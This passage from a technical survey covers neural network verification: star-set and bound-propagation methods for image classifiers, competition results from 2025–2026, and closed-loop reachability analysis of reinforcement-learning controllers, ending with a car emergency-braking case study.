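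These proofs are about very large networks, but they cover a very small range of images. Even if the attack changed a pixel by the full 255 grey levels, that pixel would change by only 0.00005 of a level within the wider segment. The proofs don't cover the rest of the line or changes in any other direction.

Tran and colleagues also compared the exact and over-approximate methods on a single image of a pepper. VGG16 was safe on every segment they tried. VGG19 was safe up to 97% of the attack. At 98%, with a width of 10⁻⁷, the exact method took 68 seconds and returned a counterexample, an image that VGG19 labels "strawberry". The over-approximate method took 64 seconds and returned "unknown". On the segment twice as wide, the exact method again found a violation and the over-approximate method again returned "unknown".

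This clearly shows the difference between a complete method and an incomplete one, but it is a weaker argument for exact analysis of large networks. The segment is so short that it probably lies entirely on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If so, running the network once on any image in the segment would have revealed the error.

Tran and colleagues attributed the limits of verification more to the size of the input set than to the size of the network. In their digit results, enlarging the input set by tripling δ from 0.005 to 0.015 made the ImageStar analysis of the medium network 24 times slower at d = 240.

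### Exact answers for one pixel

*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a faster method of exact analysis. Two members of the group had also worked on ImageStar. The method describes each set by its face lattice, which records all the set's corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and which faces contain which others. An affine layer moves the corners and leaves the rest of the lattice unchanged. The verifier can find undecided neurons and split sets without solving linear programs. It computes a neuron's value at each corner, and if the values have both signs, it splits the set and adds a new corner wherever an edge between a positive and a negative corner crosses zero.

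The method was tested on 100 CIFAR-10 images. In each image, one sensitive pixel could vary by up to ε in each colour channel. Five over-approximate methods were also run on the same images: NNV's own and four others, including the original DeepZ and DeepPoly.

| ε | Proved safe | Violated | Timed out (1 hour) | Most images proved by any over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78 | 22 | 0 | 77 |
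| 0.05 | 35 | 65 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 13 | 83 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 87 | 8 | 0 |

At the smallest perturbation, the best over-approximation is almost as good as the exact method. At ε = 0.05 it fails to verify 25 of the 35 safe images, and at ε = 0.10 it verifies none. NNV's exact star method settled 99 images at ε = 0.01 but took five times as long as the face lattice. At ε = 0.05 and above, it ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB.

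At ε = 0.01, NNV's over-approximation proved 66 images robust and the original DeepZ zonotope method proved 76, even though NNV's triangle is tighter than the zonotope's parallelogram at each ReLU. The loss must therefore arise elsewhere, possibly from the constant upper bound NNV uses for max pooling.

The face lattice works well here because one colour pixel has only three values, so the box around it has three dimensions and eight corners. A box around ten colour pixels has 30 dimensions and more than a billion corners. Even with a single pixel, the number of output sets grows quickly as ε increases. For one image, Yang and colleagues counted about 43,000 sets at ε = 0.02 and 2.7 million at ε = 0.10, which took 49 minutes to compute.

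For larger problems they offer a fast version that splits fully only at the neurons with the most influence on the output. At every other undecided neuron it keeps only one of the two pieces. The result is part of the reachable set, so this version can find errors but can't prove that there are none. They used it to attack VGG16 but proved nothing about that network. The attack changed one pixel after another until the label changed, and took about 25 seconds per pixel.

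Researchers can also use the exact sets to compare training methods. Yang and colleagues took four CIFAR-10 networks and measured how far changing one pixel could shift the output for images of planes. The average shift was 0.040 for an ordinary network and 0.034 for one trained with distillation, a supposed defence against attacks. It was 0.012 and 0.010 for two networks trained on adversarial examples. Distillation barely helped, which agrees with earlier work that found it gave little real protection.

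### Thousands of pixels, a thousandth of a grey level

The star-based tool StarV addresses the memory problem with the SparseImageStar, the sparse format mentioned in the previous section. StarV flattens each image into a column and records the position of each non-zero entry. Flattening separates neighbouring pixels that a convolution processes together, so StarV uses each entry's position to calculate where the filter maps it, without rebuilding the image.

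In the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues tested this on VGG16 with a photograph of corn. They let between 200 and 3,000 randomly chosen pixels vary independently by up to 0.001/255, a thousandth of a grey level. The time limit was 12 hours, and the machine had about 126 GB of memory.

| Attacked pixels | SparseImageStar | nnenum (another star-based tool) | ImageStar and NNV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 643 s | 744 s | out of memory |
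| 400 | 1,089 s | 1,355 s | out of memory |
| 1,000 | 2,512 s | timed out | out of memory |
| 3,000 | 7,709 s | out of memory | out of memory |

SparseImageStar proved all four cases. On a smaller, 20-pixel attack, it used at most 39 MB, while the ordinary ImageStar used up to 0.59 GB. But StarV's sparse ImageStar was slower than its ordinary one on the large digit network from 2020, and both were faster than NNV. StarV also accepts segmentation networks, but the paper's experiments with convolutional networks cover only classifiers.

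Allowing 3,000 directions of change instead of one is a big advance on the pepper experiments, but the proofs still depend on changing each pixel by far less than an ordinary image file can record. For 200 attacked pixels, the final set had 358 weights. If 200 of them came from the input, the ReLU and max pooling layers added only 158, in a network with more than 13 million ReLU neurons. A wider range would leave many more neurons undecided, and each would add another generator with its own weight.

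### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the differences between class scores instead of computing a reachable set. To prove that class t always scores higher than class s, it looks for a lower bound on t's score minus s's score. If that bound is positive, t scores higher than s on every image in the set. The verifier replaces each undecided ReLU with one straight line below its graph and one above, then works backwards from the score difference to the input to get a lower bound that is linear in the pixels. Finding the minimum of this linear expression over a box of images takes only multiplication and addition, which a graphics processor can carry out for many cases at once.

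The line below an undecided ReLU can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and the slope affects how tight the bound is. The absolute-value network from the first section is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. If the first ReLU's line has slope 1 and the second's has slope 0, the bound is y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. If the slopes are equal, the two terms cancel and the bound is y ≥ 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN starts with a set of slopes and improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks.

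If the bound is still too low, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each case. The verifier drops a case once the bound for that case proves the property, and splits the remaining cases again.

The second Greek letter, β, lets the verifier use the sign condition without solving a linear program. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound for x in the half where x ≥ 0. Minimizing x over the whole interval ignores this condition and gives −1. If β ≥ 0, then βx is never negative in this half, so x − βx is never larger than x, and any lower bound for x − βx also holds for x. With β = 1, x − βx is 0 everywhere, and the bound rises from −1 to 0.

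Exact star analysis and α,β-CROWN split on the same neurons, but exact star analysis has to follow every resulting piece to the output, while α,β-CROWN splits only as often as the one property being checked requires.

### Competition results

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs all tools on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked NNV fifth and nnenum sixth of seven tools, and reports that an alternative scoring scheme would have swapped the two. In 2026 NNV came fifth again, its Python successor n2v came eighth and nnenum came eleventh. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second that year. It also uses star sets, but as one of several techniques,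 including bound propagation and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

Ladner and colleagues' 2026 results for convolutional networks show where the star-based tools perform as well as other tools and where they fall behind. The two right-hand columns give the number of cases proved, then the number of violations found.

| Benchmark | Permitted change | Cases | α,β-CROWN | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
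| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts, from sensor data) | 5–40% in 2 to 16 inputs, for the robustness cases | 62 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 100 | 93 + 6 | 92 + 4 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | one pixel up to all 150,528 values; size not given | 18 | 18 + 0 | none |
| TinyImageNet (64 × 64 photographs) | size not given | 200 | 139 + 38 | 80 + 10 |
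| CIFAR-100 (32 × 32 photographs) | size not given | 200 | 127 + 33 | 93 + 12 |
| Certified training | 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 in every pixel | 60 | 27 + 11 | 0 + 3 |
| Traffic signs (networks with binary weights) | radius 1 to 15 | 45 | 0 + 36 | none |

The tools have now solved the first three benchmarks completely or almost completely. On Collins RUL, seven tools, including all three star-based ones, settled every case. On a fourth benchmark, which uses malware classifiers, a deliberately simple baseline settled 149 of 150 cases by looking for counterexamples and then propagating bounds without splitting.

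The VGG16 result is the most striking, since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases within a six-hour budget for the whole benchmark. NNV and nnenum also attempted the benchmark but solved no cases. By contrast, in the StarV paper, α,β-CROWN timed out after 12 hours on VGG16 with 200 attacked pixels. However, that test used a version of the network rewritten with ReLUs, and the input sets may well differ in difficulty. StarV did not enter the 2026 competition, so nobody has compared it with α,β-CROWN under the competition's conditions. The 18 proofs also reveal little about how robust VGG16 is without the size of the permitted change.

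The scores for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet understate what the tools can do on a typical image. These benchmarks exclude every case that an early version of bound propagation could prove by itself, and include some cases with known counterexamples. NNV's scores may overstate what it has proved, because its competition entry includes a mode with only probabilistic guarantees and the results don't separate those answers from ordinary proofs.

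Nobody proved a single traffic-sign case. Most of them turned out to be violations, and α,β-CROWN found 36 in the 45 cases.

### Proofs for a whole test set

The certified-training benchmark has the most informative figures on image classifiers because they cover entire test sets. For each of its six convolutional networks, α,β-CROWN tried to prove on 10,000 test images that the label stays correct when every pixel changes independently by up to a fixed radius. It had up to 1,000 seconds per image. The networks had been trained in ways designed to make such proofs possible. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the proof succeeded.

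| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

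A radius of 2/255 allows every colour channel of every pixel to change by up to two grey levels. That is 2,000 times the change in the StarV experiment, and it applies to the whole image. For about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images, no disturbance of this size can fool the standard network. The images are small, though, and networks trained for larger radii are much less accurate. Those trained for a radius of eight levels misclassify more than 40% of the undisturbed images.

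At 2/255, the timeouts leave open whether the standard or the wide network is more robust. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one has more than twice as many images that the best current verifier could not decide within 1,000 seconds each. If all of those were safe, the wide network would reach 74.61%, while the standard one could reach at most 72.62%.

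## Verifying a learned policy together with the system it controls

An image classifier gives one answer per image, and a proof only has to cover that answer. A controller's action changes the system it controls, and the controller then has to respond to the new state. Many such controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. At each step, the learning program observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the network to increase the reward it receives over time. The result is the policy, a fixed function from observed states to actions. The physical system it controls is the plant, and the two together form the closed loop.

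Training often involves a second network alongside the policy. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained a car's braking policy with an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic guides its training by estimating how much reward will follow from an action. The critic has no influence on the car after training, so the verification does not include it.

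A safety proof requires only the policy's weights, the plant's equations, a set of initial states and a set of forbidden states. Verification doesn't use the reward, because a high average reward doesn't rule out a rare crash. The same methods therefore work for networks trained to imitate an existing controller, as many of the benchmark networks were.

### Properties of the policy and properties of the loop

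*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) separates two verification problems. The first concerns only the policy, whose action must meet a certain condition for every state in some region. Property φ₃ of the collision avoidance networks is an example. For a braking policy, the condition could require the brake command to be at least half the maximum whenever the vehicle is within 20 metres of an obstacle and moving faster than 10 m/s. The verifier needs only the network, so the methods for feed-forward networks apply unchanged.

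The other problem is to prove that the closed-loop system, starting from any state in an initial set, cannot reach a forbidden state within k steps. The proof also requires the plant's equations.

A property of the policy alone neither implies nor follows from the safety of the whole system. A car can brake whenever it should and still hit an obstacle because it started too close. A policy can also choose a bad action in a state the system never reaches, so the policy-only property fails even though the system is safe. Policy-only proofs are still useful because they take less computation and an inaccurate model of the plant can't invalidate them.

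A closed-loop proof of this kind covers only the k steps computed. Covering all future time requires an invariant, a set of states that the closed-loop system can never leave. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *POLAR-Express* that invariants are still hard to compute for systems with many variables or general nonlinear equations, so most tools cover only a limited time.

### The loop, computed with sets

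The basic algorithm of Tran and colleagues assumes a plant that changes in discrete steps by a linear rule, xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ. Here x is the state, u is the action, and A and B are fixed matrices. The policy F observes Cx, where C is another fixed matrix that selects or combines state variables. The verifier then works as follows:

1. Start with the set X₀ of initial states.
2. Compute the set of actions Uₖ = F(CXₖ) by passing the observed states through the network.
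3. Compute the next set of states, Xₖ₊₁ = AXₖ + BUₖ.
4. Compare Xₖ₊₁ with the forbidden states, and return to step 2 until k reaches the limit.

A verifier fails at the addition in step 3 if it treats Xₖ and Uₖ as two separate sets, because it then combines every state with every action, including actions that the policy would never choose in that state.

When the policy u = −0.5x controls a plant with one state variable, x′ = x + u, each step halves the state, so the system converges to zero. If x starts between −1 and 1, an interval method computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adds the two ranges to get [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. The top of this range combines the state 1 with the action 0.5, but the policy outputs −0.5 in that state. The bound grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, so it is 1.5ᵏ after k steps and 57.7 after ten.

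A star set avoids this error because the state and the action share the same weight, α. The initial state is α, with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The action is −0.5α, and the next state is α − 0.5α = 0.5α. After ten steps, the state is 0.5¹⁰α, which stays within about 0.001 of zero. The interval method would report this stable system as possibly unsafe, and more steps would make the result worse.

With ReLUs in the policy, the exact analysis returns several stars of actions. Each covers the actions for one part of Xₖ, and its predicate Pⱼ specifies which part. If Xₖ has centre c and generators V, and the j-th action star has centre cⱼ and generators Vⱼ, the matching set of next states is a star with

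centre Ac + Bcⱼ, generators AV + BVⱼ and predicate Pⱼ.

The verifier can add the generators of the state star and the action star in matching pairs because generator i has the weight αᵢ in both. For a linear plant and a ReLU policy, the result is the exact reachable set. Polyhedra can also describe the exact sets of states and actions, but a separate list of inequalities for each set doesn't record which action belongs to which state. In the braking study, the sets computed with polyhedra and those computed with intervals became too large to use after two steps.

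### How the number of stars grows

Each star can split again at the next step. Consider the same plant with the policy

u = 1 − 3ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The next state is then 1 − 2|x|. The star from −1 to 1 splits at zero, and each half stretches to cover the whole range from −1 to 1. Both stars therefore split at the next step, and after ten steps there are 1,024 stars, all covering the same interval. This is the worst case for a single kink. The policy u = −0.5ReLU(x) + 0.5ReLU(−x), which equals −0.5x, splits the set only once, because each half stays on its own side of zero.

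Tran and colleagues stop the growth in the number of stars by replacing all the stars after each step with their interval hull, the smallest box that contains them. The verifier finds the box by solving two linear programs for each state variable of each star. The convex hull would fit more tightly but would take much more computation. The box becomes a new star with one new weight per state variable. The network analysis remains exact, and within the next step the state and the action still share their weights.

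In the example with 1,024 stars, the hull loses nothing, because the true set is the interval from −1 to 1. With two or more state variables, the hull discards the relations between them. Suppose a plant rotates the state (x₁, x₂) by 45 degrees about the origin at each step, and the initial set is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). The true set remains a square of the same size. But the box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide, and the next step rotates that larger box, so after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the initial square. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

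Taking the hull also removes the link to the initial states, because the new weights describe only the current box. The verifier then has to search for a counterexample by simulation. Without the hull, the exact method can find all the initial states that lead to a violation, just as it finds all the bad inputs to a network. Tran and colleagues describe this for linear plants in the 2020 tool paper.

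Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, in *Case Study*, applied this method to an underwater vehicle with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The loop contained three networks, because the researchers replaced the sonar and a nonlinear scaling function with a network each. They also replaced the vehicle's dynamics with a linear model of eight state variables. In three of four scenarios, they proved that the vehicle stays more than two metres from the centre of an obstacle until it has passed it, which took up to 30 seconds of travel. In the fourth, which started within 17 metres of the obstacle, the computed set touched the forbidden zone after 11 seconds, so the result was inconclusive.

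The initial sets in that study let each of the eight state variables vary by only 0.0001 in either direction. These variables came from fitting the model to data and have no direct physical meaning, so it's hard to tell what range of real starting positions the proofs cover. The linear model's position error also averaged about 0.6 metres in a validation run, far more than the initial sets allow for.

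### Plants with nonlinear equations

Most physical systems are nonlinear. Air drag, for example, grows with the square of speed, and the equations of a pendulum or a quadrotor contain sines and cosines. For general nonlinear systems, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one state is reachable from another, so verifiers compute a larger set that contains every reachable state.

Tran and colleagues pass this part of the problem to CORA, a reachability toolbox developed at the Technical University of Munich. CORA divides the time between two control actions into shorter steps. In each one, it replaces the equations with a linear approximation and adds a bound on the error. Around a speed of 30, for instance,

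v² = 900 + 60(v − 30) + (v − 30)².

The first two terms are the linear approximation, and the last is the error. If v lies between 29 and 31, the error lies between 0 and 1. If v lies between 20 and 40, the error can reach 100. A set ten times as wide therefore has an error bound 100 times as large, which is one reason verifiers often split the initial set into small pieces.

CORA returns the states as zonotopes. Every zonotope is also a star, so the last one can go straight into the policy to find the next set of actions. But the plant analysis now adds its own error, even if the network analysis is exact. Wang and colleagues place this combination among the methods that pass only the range of the actions to the plant. The shared weights that kept the linear example stable don't carry through in the same way.

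### Properties that aren't linear in the state

A forbidden region often depends on a quantity that the verifier must calculate from the state, such as time to collision. At constant speed, time to collision equals the distance d divided by the speed v, which is not a linear function of d and v.

For a quantity g(x) of this kind, Tran and colleagues find its smallest and largest values over each reachable set Xₖ. The system is safe if the interval between them never overlaps the forbidden values. Suppose d = 11 + α and v = 4.5 + 0.5α, with α between −1 and 1. The time to collision then lies between 2.4 and 2.5 seconds. Using only the separate ranges, with d from 10 to 12 and v from 4 to 5, gives 2 to 3 seconds. A verifier can therefore prove a required minimum of 2.3 seconds with the star but not with the separate ranges.

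Finding the minimum and maximum is a nonlinear optimisation problem, and many solvers can stop at a local optimum that isn't the global one. The computed interval would then be too small, and the verifier could report an unsafe system as safe. A sound proof needs a solver that guarantees bounds on the true minimum and maximum.

### From which initial states is the policy safe?

To find how fast a car can safely be travelling when the policy takes over, Tran and colleagues start with a range of speeds proven safe. They keep raising its upper end by a small amount δ and verifying again until a proof fails. They say that the last speed proven safe is within δ of the highest safe speed, but this is true only if a real violation caused the failure. If over-approximation caused it, the speed found is still safe, but the true limit could be much higher.

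The analysis can also run backwards from the forbidden states. Gupta and Hwang (2020) did this on two test problems in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, a year after Tran and colleagues considered it generally intractable for neural network controllers. The plant's equations are unknown, so a second network learns them from observed transitions. Gupta and Hwang estimate bounds on that network's prediction error from data held back from training, then treat the error as adversarial, allowing it to take any value within those bounds.

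One method first computes all states reachable from the initial set. If any of them is forbidden, it computes all states from which the controlled system can reach the forbidden region. Removing these from the initial set leaves the initial states from which the policy is safe, so a user could still deploy the policy by starting it only from those states.

Gupta and Hwang represent a set as the region where some function is zero or negative, and they solve a partial differential equation to find how the function changes over time. The set can then have any shape, including one with holes or dents, which a single star cannot describe. But the usual solvers store the function on a grid, which at 100 points per variable needs 100 million points for a system with four state variables and 10²⁴ for one with twelve. The guarantee also depends on the error bounds, which are statistical estimates.

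### Turning the network into a plant

Ivanov and colleagues took a different approach with their tool Verisig. Tools for nonlinear plants already existed, so they rewrote the network as differential equations that such a tool could process. Their policies use the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), instead of the ReLU. For a fixed input x, define g(t) = σ(tx). This function starts at g(0) = 0.5, reaches g(1) = σ(x), and follows the equation

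dg/dt = x · g · (1 − g).

To evaluate a neuron, Verisig runs this equation for one unit of artificial time. With x = 2, for example, g rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, which is σ(2). Each layer becomes one phase of a hybrid system, which follows one set of differential equations for a while and then switches to another. Verisig joins this system to the plant and passes both to Flow*, a reachability tool for nonlinear and hybrid systems.

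They tested it on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a car has to climb a hill that is too steep for its engine. The position p and velocity v follow the rules

p′ = p + v and v′ = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p).

The engine adds at most 0.0015 to the velocity per step, while gravity can take away 0.0025, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A policy usually counts as successful if its average reward is at least 90 over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues instead tried to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. In this proof, the reward appears only in the property, and the verifier adds it up along the path like any other quantity.

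The policy had two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. It acted very differently from different starting points, which made the reachable sets too large, so the starting range was split into 13 pieces. The property was proved for 12 of them, covering 95% of the range, in about three hours altogether. The proof failed for positions between −0.6 and −0.59, and a simulation from −0.6 gave a reward of 88. An average reward over random starts could easily hide such a small weak spot.

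### Carrying a polynomial instead of a set

Flow* describes the states with Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial in the initial state x₀ plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. In the linear example above, the state after one step is 0.5x₀ + [0, 0]. The action is a polynomial in the same x₀, so the errors in the state and action don't multiply as they do with separate intervals. A star also preserves the connection between state and action, but with linear functions of its weights. Taylor models can also represent curved relations, but they take more computation.

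To use Taylor models with a network, the verifier needs a polynomial that approximates the network's output and a guaranteed bound on the error. Two early tools, Sherlock and ReachNN, approximated the whole network at once. Tran and colleagues considered Sherlock's approach the most scalable of its time, since it could analyse 50 steps with a 500-neuron policy in 1,081 seconds. But approximating the whole network requires samples from across the input region. According to Wang and colleagues, these tools cannot handle systems with more than a few dimensions.

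*POLAR* (2021) introduced a method that builds the polynomial layer by layer, one neuron at a time. Each neuron's approximation then has a single input variable, however many state variables the system has. A Taylor expansion needs derivatives, which the ReLU lacks at zero, so the method can instead use Bernstein polynomials, which depend only on the function's values at evenly spaced points.

On the interval from −1 to 1, the second-order Bernstein polynomial for ReLU is p(x) = (x + 1)²/4, built from the ReLU's values of 0, 0 and 1 at the points −1, 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that such a polynomial never falls below the ReLU and that the gap is widest at zero, where it is p(0) = 0.25. The true output therefore lies between p(x) − 0.25 and p(x). A first-order polynomial gives a straight band of height 0.5, the same parallelogram that a zonotope uses, so the second-order polynomial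 halves the error. On one benchmark, this tighter bound helped reduce the running time from 7.1 seconds with the original POLAR to 1.8 seconds with POLAR-Express.

Approximating one neuron more closely doesn't always give a smaller final error. Wang and colleagues approximated a sigmoid with two polynomials and fed the same uncertain input into both. The polynomial with the smaller approximation error produced a final error interval almost twice as wide as the other. POLAR-Express therefore tries Taylor and Bernstein polynomials and chooses between them after combining each with its input.

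The wrapping effect also widens the error intervals, because each layer multiplies them by a matrix. POLAR and POLAR-Express delay the conversion to a box by storing the original interval together with the product of all the matrices so far. In the rotation example, eight turns of 45 degrees make a full circle, so the product of the eight matrices leaves the square unchanged. Converting to a box after each turn would have made it 16 times as wide.

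CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for networks, which are like zonotopes except that their generators can be multiplied by products and powers of the weights. For example, a polynomial zonotope can represent the curve of points (α, α²), whereas any star that contains the curve must also contain the region between it and its chord. Wang and colleagues point out that, unlike Taylor models, polynomial zonotopes don't express the current state as a function of the initial state.

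Wang and colleagues compared their tool, POLAR-Express, with six others and found it the fastest and most precise. It did not take part in the most recent competition, so there is no direct comparison with the current versions of competing tools.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers compare closed-loop verifiers each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools, none of them star-based, and 12 benchmarks, all run on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network from the α,β-CROWN family with Taylor models from Flow*. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. immrax tracks lower and upper bounds or polytopes through time, and assumes that the policy reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

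The table gives the results of the three tools that used the standard control intervals, with times in seconds.

| Benchmark | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | safe distance for 5 s | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU policy | stay in a box for 20 s | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 65.6 |
| Unicycle model of a car | reach a target within 10 s | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 |
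| Single pendulum | stay in an angle range from 0.5 to 1 s | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | stay in a box for 1 s | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67.3 | proved, 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" policy | stay in a smaller box for 0.4 s | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | violated, 0.4 |
| Airplane | limit sideways drift and angles for 2 s | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 |
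| Attitude of a rigid body | avoid a region for 3 s | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | reach and hold a height within 5 s | proved, 33.4 | proved, 3,465.8 | unknown, 9.5 |
| Robot navigation, standard policy | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal at 6 s | proved, 411.6 | proved, 134.9 | not proved |
| Robot navigation, policy trained on sets | same | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22.5 | proved, 7.6 |
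| Spacecraft docking | keep to a speed limit for 40 s | unknown, 95.0 | no result | unknown, 7.5 |
| Pole on a cart | balanced from 8 to 10 s | smaller set only, 227.2 | unknown, 6.5 | no result |

Most of these problems take seconds to solve, but the harder ones often require splitting the initial set. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and the standard navigation policy's into 640. JuliaReach needed 240 pieces for the cart with the rotating weight, although the other two tools were much faster on that problem.

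Several results hold only for smaller initial sets, whose volume shrinks much more than the range of any one variable. CORA proved the pole-balancing property after reducing the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property after shrinking six ranges to 1% of their width, which leaves one trillionth of the volume. For spacecraft docking, it halved the ranges of the two velocities, which leaves a quarter of the set.

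The twelfth benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a collision avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. Its specification requires safety for every acceleration the pilot might choose. With up to three choices at each of ten steps, there are up to 59,049 sequences. The tools considered only one choice per step, either always the middle acceleration or always the worst immediate choice, which brings the aircraft closer together. With the middle acceleration, they proved safety for two of the four initial climb rates and found violations for the other two. With the worst immediate choice, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety in only one case. Even that proof doesn't cover every sequence, because a different acceleration at one step can change the later advice.

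The timing of the policy's actions can also change the verification result. With continuous feedback, immrax found that the single pendulum violates its requirement, while the other tools proved it safe with an action every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be correct because they describe different closed loops. The very short run times of immrax, such as 0.12 seconds for cruise control, therefore aren't directly comparable with those of the other tools.

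No tool reached a verdict on spacecraft docking or the cart-pole for the full initial set. The docking policy was trained with reinforcement learning, and the spacecraft's dynamics are linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends on the spacecraft's distance from its target and is nonlinear in the state. CORA's computed set also grew uncontrollably over the 40 steps, although the simulated paths looked stable. CORA would therefore need both a better check of the speed limit and a way to keep the set small.

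The returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025. The main improvement is that JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum now takes 14 minutes instead of 40. The policies are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The verifier has to pass its set through the policy again at every control step, and the error from one step enters the next. The pole on a cart needs an action every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds takes 500 passes through the network.

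## The emergency braking and cruise control studies

Tran and colleagues presented the closed-loop algorithm of the previous section in a 2019 study, where they applied it to two driving systems. One stops a car in front of a stationary vehicle, using a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The other keeps a car at a safe distance behind a moving one, using networks that imitate an existing controller.

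### The braking policy and its loop

The car drives at a constant speed until its perception component detects a stationary vehicle ahead. The policy then controls the brake. It takes the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed as inputs and outputs a braking force between 0 and 1. The policy is a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons.

Tran and colleagues trained the braking controller for 1,000 episodes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an actor-critic method called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Each episode began about 100 metres from the obstacle, at a random speed between 90 and 100 km/h (25 to 27.8 m/s). The reward is zero while the car is moving. A collision brings a penalty proportional to the impact. Stopping within 5 metres of the obstacle brings no penalty, but stopping at a greater distance d brings a penalty of 20 + 1.6(d − 5), which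 is 28 points at 10 metres. In one plotted run, the car started 97.3 metres away at 25.55 m/s and stopped 1.88 metres from the obstacle after 128 steps of 1/15 second. It decelerated by 3 m/s² on average, about a quarter of the deceleration under full braking.

For the proof, they replaced the simulator with a linear plant that has two state variables, the distance d and the speed v:

d′ = d − v/15 and v′ = v + u/15.

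Here u is the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. If a car is 97 metres away, moving at 25.2 m/s and decelerating at 3 m/s², then one step later it is 95.32 metres away and moving at 25 m/s.

The policy outputs a braking force, but the plant takes an acceleration as input. Tran and colleagues therefore trained another network, with 80 neurons, to calculate the acceleration from the force and the speed. The proof covers the loop, including this network, but not the perception component, so it assumes that the policy receives the correct distance.

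### Fifty steps with four kinds of set

The conversion network takes force and speed together as input, which makes this loop hard for older methods. Methods that use polyhedra or intervals lose the link between each force and its speed. With initial distances from 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds from 25.2 to 25.5 m/s, after only two steps both methods produced sets too wide for a proof. Stars keep that link, so the verifier can combine force and speed into one vector without adding pairs that never occur.

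The two star methods had these running times on a four-core laptop:

| Steps | Exact star | Over-approximate star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 s | 10 s |
| 10 | 32 s | 21 s |
| 20 | 163 s | 43 s |
| 30 | 400 s | 64 s |
| 40 | 532 s | 83 s |
| 50 | 831 s | 104 s |

The over-approximate method keeps only one box after each step and takes about two seconds per step throughout, while the exact method slows down as the number of stars grows. Tran and colleagues compared the two methods' bounds and found that the over-approximation error was almost zero for the first 45 steps and very small for the last five.

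Boxes did much worse in the rotation example of the previous section, probably because a rotation moves a different corner of the box to the edge each time, while the braking plant mostly preserves the order of the cars. The car that starts farthest away and slowest tends to stay that way, so the same corner keeps giving the correct bound.

### Time to collision

The safety property uses time to collision (TTC), the time until the car would hit the obstacle if it kept its current acceleration. At constant speed this is d/v. With an acceleration a other than zero, it is the earliest solution of vt + ½at² = d:

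TTC = (v − √(v² + 2ad)) / (−a).

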